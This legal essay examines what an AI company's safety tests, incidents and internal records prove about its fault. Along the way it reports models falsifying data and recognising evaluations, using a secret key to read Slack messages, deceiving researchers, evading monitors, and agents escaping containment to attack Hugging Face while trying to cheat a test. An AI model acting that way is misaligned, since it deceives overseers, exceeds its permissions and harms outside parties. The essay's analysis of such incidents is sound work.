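The argument also works only against the demand that one company stop by itself. A company can instead delay a particular model, spend more on safeguards, or support binding limits on everyone. It can also promise to stop if its main rivals do, under terms that each can verify. The company gives up very little by making that promise unless its rivals accept, and if they do, it can no longer object that it would be stopping alone.

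## What do a company's own tests prove that it knew?

Everything said so far about the medication chatbot's danger is based on one test, in which it gave 4 dangerous answers in 20,000 conversations. The test report proves that the managers had seen the chatbot fail. An injured patient's lawyer would argue that it also proves they knew to expect 2,000 dangerous answers a month, but whether they knew how often the chatbot would fail with real patients depends on how the firm ran the test.

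### How a test produces a rate

To measure an error rate, a company runs a model on a set of prompts and has a grader, often another AI model, decide which answers are failures. Each of these steps can make the result misleading.

Developers often choose hard test prompts because easy ones no longer show differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes benchmarks that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average traffic. Its jailbreak tests use attack prompts written by other AI models, and it runs them without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. Suppose a model fails 10% of hard test prompts, but only 1 in 10,000 real conversations is as hard. Those conversations would add 1 failure per 100,000 conversations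 to the real-world rate.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). To estimate a real-world rate, a company would therefore need to know how explicitly its customers write their instructions.

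A test can also understate the danger if its users don't resemble the real ones. In an earlier example, the chatbot gave a dangerous answer to 1 in 40 parents who asked about infant doses. If only 100 of the 20,000 test conversations concerned infants, there is about an 8% chance that none of those 100 would include a dangerous answer.

Graders make mistakes as well. Suppose a grader misses 1 dangerous answer in 5 and wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000. If 4 of the 20,000 answers were dangerous, the grader would flag about 23 answers, including about 20 false alarms. Staff who reviewed every flagged answer could remove the false alarms, but they wouldn't see the dangerous answers the grader missed. Companies also set up tests incorrectly. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test.

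A model may behave better in a test than in use, and this is the hardest error to correct. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. If a model misbehaved only when it detected no test, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be half the true rate if it detected half the tests, and zero if it detected them all.

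### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the chatbot's test had found no dangerous answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. For 20,000 conversations that is 0.015%, the 95% confidence limit of 1 in 6,700 mentioned earlier. A chatbot with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. At 0.015%, 10 million conversations a month would still produce 1,500 dangerous answers and seven or eight serious injuries.

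| Dangerous answers in 20,000 conversations | Best estimate for a month | Highest monthly number the test doesn't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,600 |

The firm's own limit was 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, or 100 a month. To show that the chatbot meets this limit, the firm would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A manager who approves the launch after 20,000 clean conversations doesn't know whether the chatbot is within the limit. Even the 300,000 figure assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 20,000 were rewordings of 200 questions, the test might be little more informative than 200 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

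I think a firm with a clean test is closer to knowing how large the risk could be than to being ignorant of it. Anyone who understands the test knows that failures are still possible, so the managers can't say the possibility never occurred to them. When OpenAI's Astra made no attempt to break into surrounding systems in one test, the company wrote that this did not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. But a firm that can't rule out 1,500 dangerous answers doesn't necessarily expect that many, so a court shouldn't treat the upper bound as the managers' forecast.

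What the managers should have expected after a test depends partly on what they had reason to believe before it. Suppose they had added a filter and thought it equally likely that it would stop every dangerous answer or do nothing, leaving the rate at 1 in 5,000 conversations. If they then ran 20,000 test conversations and saw no dangerous answers, the chance that the filter does nothing would be about 2%, and their trust in it would have the factual basis that German courts look for. If they ran only 2,000 and saw none, the chance would still be 40%, and they would be close to guessing. If another 18,000 test conversations would have cost little, an American jury could reasonably call the decision to launch after only 2,000 reckless.

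How much a clean result proves also depends on how thoroughly the company searched. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts, and that the company found a fourth incident in them in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Its first count was honest but wrong, and the wider search gave it much better reason to believe the second.

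*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formula for when a company counts as knowing a fact. The score is (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ), where ε is the error rate of the company's best procedure for establishing the fact, T is how long the procedure takes and τ is a reference time. The company knows the fact if the score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes. Suppose the chatbot firm could learn from its logs in an hour, with a 10% chance of error, that infants face a special risk. With a reference time of one day, the score is 0.86. If the threshold were 0.8, the firm would "know" of the risk even if nobody had looked. The score is a sensible measure of what a firm ought to have found out, which matters for negligence, and it could help to show wilful blindness if the firm deliberately avoided the search. But it can't show that the firm accepted the harm, because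 accepting a harm requires having thought of it.

### Published failure rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million weekly users that Dataconomy (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related answers that met OpenAI's standards in testing rose from 77% to 91%. KTNV reported that independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

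OpenAI built these tests from cases its models handled badly, as it explained in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, so we can't multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users and conclude that it knew it would fail 108,000 people a week. Yet if only 0.09% of those users received a bad answer, a hundredth of the test rate, that would still be more than 1,000 people a week. An answer can fall short of OpenAI's standards without hurting anyone. The figures therefore show that OpenAI knew some failures would continue among vulnerable users, but not how many people it expected to come to harm.

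In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that some content had got through because its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations, underestimated how serious that content was. These admissions are more useful to a claimant than a percentage because they identify where the danger is and suggest a precaution. But OpenAI also described the repairs it was making, which is evidence that it hadn't accepted the failures.

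The newer figures for Astra cover a wider range of behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows these results as jailbreak rates, alongside figures from the system card. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

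| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Why the real-world rate may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts that got help | 8.5% | 41% | OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat the model's refusals |
| Prompt injection succeeding within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% | Testers selected 1,810 attacks |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace tasks, under the default policy | 3.0% | 8.0% | The tasks were deliberately ambiguous |
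| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding tasks | 0.063% (34 of 54,218) | 0.135% (73 of 54,218) | The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and an AI monitor graded them |

The coding figure is probably the closest of these to a rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI took the tasks from its employees' real work. With 34 flags, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09% given chance variation alone. In one flagged run, the user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI regards the simulation mainly as a guide to the risk inside the company, since outside customers use the model differently.

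All these rates count bad outputs or actions, but the legal question is about harm. The medication example assumes that 1 dangerous answer in 200 causes a serious injury, but OpenAI published its rates without a figure for how often bad outputs or actions lead to harm. A prosecutor who proved that the company knew of the 0.063% rate would still have to prove what harm it expected to result.

### Evidence too weak to exclude the risk

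For the most serious risks, a company may have no useful failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, was low. It lists among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in October for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher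 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review but made no redactions, which makes the criticism more credible. There had also been an earlier warning in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

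The October review both helps and hurts Anthropic on the question of fault. Anthropic can point out that informed outsiders agreed with its conclusion, which makes it hard to argue that the company had secretly reconciled itself to a catastrophe. But it can no longer say that it thought its evidence settled the question. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. If the reviewers are right, its models were safe mostly for a different reason, which gets weaker as the models become more capable. If Anthropic released a much more capable model on the same kind of evidence, the review would support a charge of recklessness far better than it does for the July models.

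### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI's record in August and September 2026 gives a court more evidence of what the company knew, because it repeatedly changed its plans after seeing test results. The changes followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know of the attack until a week later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company had turned off its production safeguards for the testing. The Astra model wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring.

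On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI slowed down because it could not rule out a danger.

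By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later but initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, Wheatley (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company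 had also paused training its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

A lawyer trying to prove that OpenAI accepted Astra's harms would start by showing that it released the model to the public despite what it knew on 3 September. OpenAI knew that Astra could be a powerful hacking tool, that 8.5% of its cyber jailbreak prompts had worked against the model, and that Astra had attacked outside targets in 12% of one set of simulations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

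The evidence that OpenAI did not accept the harms is stronger. It delayed the release by several weeks and restricted features it hoped to sell, even though Forlini reports that it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. It also paid for extra monitoring and warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. These efforts to avoid harm were costly, so they count for more than OpenAI's statement of belief. OpenAI also had some factual basis for its confidence, since the new model did much better than the old one in nearly every published safety comparison.

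The cancellation is the best evidence, because it bears on Frank's question of whether someone would have gone ahead if certain of the harm. OpenAI had a model close to launch, learned that it behaved badly and gave up the release, which shows there was a level of known misbehaviour it wouldn't tolerate. This holds even if OpenAI feared a scandal or a lawsuit more than the harm itself. The Turin judges counted the chief executive's self-interest in his favour, and a company that cancels a product to protect its reputation hasn't accepted the harm either.

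The cancellation proves less about GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. But OpenAI now knew that a closely related model had tried to deceive its researchers. If the same behaviour in Astra later harmed customers, they could fairly ask whether OpenAI had retested the model.

On this record, I doubt a German court would find dolus eventualis, at least for harm from risks that OpenAI tested and tried to reduce. An American recklessness case would start out stronger, because OpenAI disclosed on the day of release that it was aware of the risks. The parties would then dispute whether the risk was substantial and whether the model's benefits, and the safeguards available at the time, justified taking it.

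### How much each kind of evidence proves

The table below ranks evidence from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the highest level of fault that each item can reasonably support without further evidence of motive or attitude, assuming the harm occurred and was serious.

| Evidence | What it shows | Fault level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| General awareness that AI systems make mistakes | The company could have foreseen some failure | Negligence, if it then failed to test or take other reasonable care |
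| A measured rate of the failure that caused the harm | It knew of that kind of failure and had an estimate of its frequency | Conscious negligence; recklessness if the risk was also substantial and unjustified |
| A rate above the company's own limit | It knew the risk was larger than it had itself called acceptable | Recklessness in most cases |
| A launch rule that managers waived for this system | Somebody considered the excess risk and decided to go ahead | Recklessness, and the beginnings of a case for dolus eventualis |
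| Real incidents of the same kind, left unfixed | It knew that the failure was hurting people and let it continue | Dolus eventualis; substantial certainty if the victims form a small enough class |

What a company's limit proves depends on its purpose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is a reason to investigate further. OpenAI's Critical level similarly calls for stronger safeguards and doesn't forbid release. The medication firm's limit, by contrast, defines how dangerous the chatbot may be at launch, though the managers might still argue that the limit was too strict.

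A waiver matters because it shows that someone made a decision. A manager who signs an exception for a chatbot that failed its test can't claim the unresolved doubt that the Italian joint sections found insufficient for intent. The stated reason still matters. "Pharmacists would injure more patients while we wait" is an argument that the risk is justified, while "we'll miss our quarterly revenue target" suggests that the manager put revenue ahead of patients.

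Changing a rule in advance is weaker evidence that a company accepted a harm than waiving the rule for a particular model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic relied on the general argument against stopping while others continue. The change makes a later decision to continue easier to defend under the company's own rules, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had accepted any specific harm. The evidence would be much stronger if a company changed its rule the week after a model failed it.

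Real incidents remove most of the doubt about whether a test rate carries over to ordinary use, and they can happen during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The sample is small, so the true rate under those conditions could be from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 3, but the effects were real. The problem was not left unfixed, as the institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

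The medication firm would reach the last row if three hospitals reported that its chatbot had told parents to give infants the same tenfold overdose, its engineers found the cause, and its managers left the answer in place until the next quarterly update. The managers would then know the danger was real without further testing. If they instead blocked infant questions that afternoon, the reports would be evidence of how quickly they acted.

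## Does testing protect a company or incriminate it?

Most of the evidence against the medication firm comes from its own files. If it had never run the 20,000 test conversations, a patient's lawyer would have no failure rate to show a jury, and the managers could say they did not know how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice. A firm that measures a risk and goes ahead may therefore look worse in court than one that never measured it. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s, though the common account of the case is partly wrong.

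### What happened with the Pinto

In its 1977 investigation *Pinto Madness*, the magazine Mother Jones blamed Ford for waiting eight years to make inexpensive improvements to the Pinto. It attributed the delay to an internal cost-benefit analysis that placed a dollar value on human life.

Ford did write a cost-benefit analysis of fuel leaks in 1973, because the federal road-safety regulator was considering a new standard. The heading in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), which printed the figures, shows that the analysis concerned leaks in a rollover test, whereas the fires that made the Pinto notorious followed rear-end collisions. Ford's analysis covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, when only about two million Pintos were on the road.

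The memo estimated that an $11 change to each vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per burn and $700 per vehicle, the benefit was $49.5 million and the cost was $137.5 million. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) considers $200,000 far too low and traces it to typical court awards, which replace a victim's lost income and don't measure what people would pay to avoid a risk of dying. But the regulator had itself published a figure of about $200,000 in 1972. If the other figures were right, the benefit would have equaled the cost at about $690,000 per death.

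The famous civil case began in May 1972, when a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car braked but hit it at about 28 to 37 mph, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award, relying heavily on Ford's crash tests. Crashes at 21 mph had driven the fuel tank forward and punctured it. Ford had also tested modified cars that did better, so it knew of remedies as well as the danger. The cost document the judges discussed was an April 1971 report, not the rollover memo. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to add a protective cover or lining to the tank in all Ford's cars, at $4 to $8 a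 car, to save $20.9 million. The judges found enough evidence that Ford had acted with "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury.

Ford had objected that a jury could condemn almost any design on this basis, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The court agreed that a company must be aware that injury is probable, not just possible, but it thought the jury had understood this. It also noted that when a prototype failed, engineers in the industry were expected to redesign it and test again. Ford was at fault for selling the car unchanged after the tests, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it would have been better off skipping them.

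In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Indiana had charged the company with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of only $30,000, after a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in August 1978 and three young women died. The judge kept out Ford's tests on earlier Pintos because the design had changed. A hospital orderly also testified that one of the women had told him the car was stopped on the highway, which would have made the impact much faster than the prosecution claimed. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would have treated the tests.

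In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, Epstein argued that the state should never have brought the case. Tort law asks manufacturers to apply something like the Hand formula, so it would be perverse to make applying it a crime. Epstein would have required proof that Ford's own officials believed the design was unreasonably dangerous. But he also thought a manufacturer's refusal to run any safety tests could be reckless if it came from utter indifference to customers and the car had a hidden tendency to explode.

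### Do jurors punish the calculation?

Car makers later had reason to fear that their own memos would be used against them in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were burned in a Chevrolet, though the judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs had used a 1973 memo in which an engineer calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car.

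In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors object to such an analysis even when it is sound. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a story about a car maker that had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten deaths. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi added two more versions of the story and 206 more people.

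| What participants read about the company | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| It valued each life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It valued each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
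| Its analyses had led to other safety improvements, but this change cost too much | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most troubling. The change cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed the regulator's test, yet the company that applied that test faced an award ten times as large as the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the $3 million figure and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that hostility to such analyses was unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto.

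However, the experiment doesn't show whether participants gave larger awards because they disliked the arithmetic or because the companies knew the danger, which jurors are legally supposed to consider. The company in the first row believed the risk was insignificant, while the others had counted the expected deaths and gone ahead. Participants also answered a survey without deliberating as a jury would. And none of the companies in the table found a danger and fixed it before anyone was hurt, which is the main reason to test.

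Even when the company did no analysis, 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. The last row suggests that a company can offset most of the disadvantage of doing an analysis by showing that its analyses usually made its products safer.

A newer experiment suggests that jurors don't always react badly to error rates. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in the journal *NEJM AI* on about 1,300 American adults who read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no AI. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist if they were told that half of the AI's alarms were false. They were also more lenient if the AI had missed the problem too and they were told that it wrongly cleared only 1 scan in 100, presumably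 because this made the problem seem hard to spot.

The radiologist's position differs from that of a company that sells an AI system, because the error rates helped to explain an honest mistake and nobody had used them to decide that a safeguard cost too much. A chatbot firm could hope for similar leniency if it used its failure rate to show why it trusted a filter, but it should expect much less if the rate appears in a memo next to the price of a filter it left out.

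### When not looking counts against a company

A company that avoids testing may hope to avoid knowledge, but the doctrine of wilful blindness limits that strategy. The leading American authority is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court case about a deep fryer. A Hong Kong company bought a French firm's fryer and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found no problem, but the fryer was patented in the United States. The copier was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent.

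The court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge only if the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Withholding information from the lawyer helped to satisfy the second condition. The court rejected a looser test that would have covered anyone who knew of a risk and was indifferent to it.

Merely failing to test usually meets neither condition. A firm that skips a test on infant doses because it is behind schedule, or because nobody thought of infants, doesn't believe that the chatbot is probably dangerous to them and hasn't deliberately avoided finding out. It would be different if an engineer reported that the chatbot had confused pounds with kilograms in nearly every quick trial, and a manager cancelled the full test so that there would be no result.

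Even then, wilful blindness may add little, because the manager already knows enough about the danger to be charged with recklessness. The doctrine matters mainly where a rule requires knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it can establish only knowledge of an existing fact, such as a defect in the filter, and not practical certainty that somebody would be hurt.

Negligence law does more to discourage ignorance, because it judges a company by what a reasonable company would have found out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn an insulation worker of the danger. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested how its products affected such workers. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products as thoroughly as the danger warrants. A chatbot company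 couldn't defend itself against a similar claim by showing that its files contained no evidence of the danger.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. Skipping these tests is itself a breach of the Act. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model would usually fall outside this duty, though other rules may apply to it.

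Ignorance also weakens the German defence of trust, because a manager who never tested the filter has few facts to support it. But a manager who never thought of the danger may not need that defence, since this would be unconscious negligence at most. Not testing can therefore still leave a person better off in criminal law.

### Two signals from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Afterwards, a law firm's alert of 3 August, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), advised companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it. When a test calls for weaker controls, the record should cover the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. According to the alert, such a record "can be an effective defense to a recklessness theory".

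The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued on 20 August, ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no time limit and isn't confined to the July test.

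The advice and the subpoena conflict less than they seem to. A recorded concern proves only that somebody noticed a possible problem. If the file also contains a serious response, such as a new test or a reason to think the concern was mistaken, it supports the defence that the lawyers describe. If there was no response, the company is closer to Ford's position in *Grimshaw*. A company with no safety process could still have records to hand over, because Alabama also asked for material about concerns that safety policies were lacking.

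The subpoena's effect on staff is more worrying. An engineer who expects her name to be on a list given to the state, and perhaps to testify against her employer, may decide not to put her doubts in writing. Fifteen states had asked OpenAI on 3 August not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing, but a casual warning to a colleague may not count as that. Investigators who want companies to find dangers early would do better to ask first for the concerns and the company's responses, and to seek names only where they matter.

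### Who gains from not looking?

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who thought good governance records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. The word "responsible" matters because the value of a test depends on what the company does with the result.

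| What the medication firm did | Claim for compensation | Case for recklessness or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Strong if a reasonable firm would have tested | Weak, unless the danger was obvious or managers avoided the result |
| Tested and fixed what it found | Fewer injuries, and weaker claims | Weak |
| Tested and went ahead for a good reason, such as a worse alternative | Weak in negligence | Weak in law, less predictable before a jury |
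| Tested and went ahead to save money | Strong | Strong |

A firm that is willing to fix the problems it finds should test, because it can move to the second row. A firm that already suspects it wouldn't pay for a fix is the most tempted not to test, and the temptation grows as fewer victims recover compensation. The $2 million filter would prevent $9.6 million of injuries a year. If every injured patient won full compensation, the firm would save money by finding the problem and installing the filter. But if only one in five did, the filter would save the firm just $1.92 million, slightly less than it costs. By not testing, the firm avoids both the expense of the filter and the evidence that it refused to pay for it.

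For wrongdoing that is hard to detect, Viscusi proposes dividing the penalty by the chance of detection. If that chance is one in five, the total award would be five times the harm, which would make the filter worth buying again. However, an award that exceeds compensation generally requires proof of something worse than negligence, and a firm that didn't test its system has avoided creating the best proof.

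General Motors shows what can happen when a company stops investigating the risks of its products. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch, and by early 2015 the administrator of its compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims. Viscusi found no mention of any systematic safety study in the company's 315-page internal report. Staff had instructions to avoid words such as "defect", and managers agreed to proposals that everyone knew would go nowhere. He infers that this culture was probably a reaction to the earlier verdicts. People kept dying because of a cheap part that staff did not discuss openly. Even the company's early count of 13 deaths would have justified a $100 million recall at the government's value of $9.1 million per life.

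Viscusi would therefore stop plaintiffs from using a company's risk analysis if it followed the government's methods and found that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost. The company could still use the analysis in its own defence. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out, the company would get no protection. This might work for cars, where the regulator publishes a method and a value for a life. There is no agreed way to turn an AI system's jailbreak rate into an expected number of injuries, so a developer could choose favourable assumptions and then keep them from the jury.

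On balance, a company that expects scrutiny and can afford to fix its product is safer testing it, but where injuries are hard to trace, a company can still sometimes avoid liability by choosing not to learn about its product's faults. A duty to test prevents more of this than the doctrine of wilful blindness does, because a regulator can enforce the duty before anyone is hurt and without proving what a manager suspected.

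## Whose knowledge counts inside a company?

It is even harder to prove what a manager suspected when different people hold the facts that show a launch is dangerous. Suppose the medication firm's testers know how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its sales staff know how many conversations to expect, and a doctor it employs knows how often a dangerous answer causes a serious injury. Multiplying their figures gives an estimate of ten serious injuries a month. But if nobody does this, the executive who approves the launch may have seen only a slide describing the chatbot as "99.98% safe".

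Recklessness requires someone to notice a risk and take it anyway. The testers noticed the risk, but the executive who approved the launch did not, so no one person did both. A court could still find the firm negligent, because a reasonable firm would have passed the figures on. To find it reckless, the court needs a rule for treating what people in the firm knew and decided as the firm's own state of mind.

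### Rules for attributing knowledge

English courts traditionally treated only the knowledge and conduct of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price after it had run out of the cheaper packets, and the store manager hadn't noticed. The House of Lords held that his failing wasn't Tesco's own, because he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will".

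The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened this rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. A company now commits such an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. This could include an AI company's head of safety. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included a provision to extend the rule to every offence. But the senior manager must personally have the required state of mind, so the rule doesn't make the company liable if the testers knew and the senior manager didn't.

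In American federal courts, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits an offence within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine, *respondeat superior*, to corporate crime in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). The *Model Penal Code* is narrower for most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a high-ranking manager authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence.

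Even *respondeat superior* requires one guilty employee, but in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, since a company could otherwise avoid knowing anything by dividing up its work.

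Courts disagree about how far this collective-knowledge doctrine goes. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let a jury find that a contractor knew its claims were false by combining facts that its employees held innocently. The Bank of New England court looked separately for wilfulness, and found it in evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. Attitudes can't be combined the way facts can. Pooling would give the medication firm all three figures, but it wouldn't show that anyone had decided to accept ten injuries.

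Dutch law separates a company's guilt from that of its managers. In a judgment of 26 April 2016, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a company can act with intent even if none of the people acting for it did, because a court may infer intent from its policy or from how it actually operated. A manager is guilty of leading the company's offence if they actively directed it. They can also be guilty if they had the power and duty to prevent the offence, did nothing, and knowingly accepted a considerable chance that it would happen. A director who lets a dangerous practice continue can therefore be guilty, but only if they knew about it.

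### What OpenAI's staff knew

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

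The table follows the account that OpenAI gave in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date | Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Didn't alert the people who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Security responders | Agents in a hacking test using an internal server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
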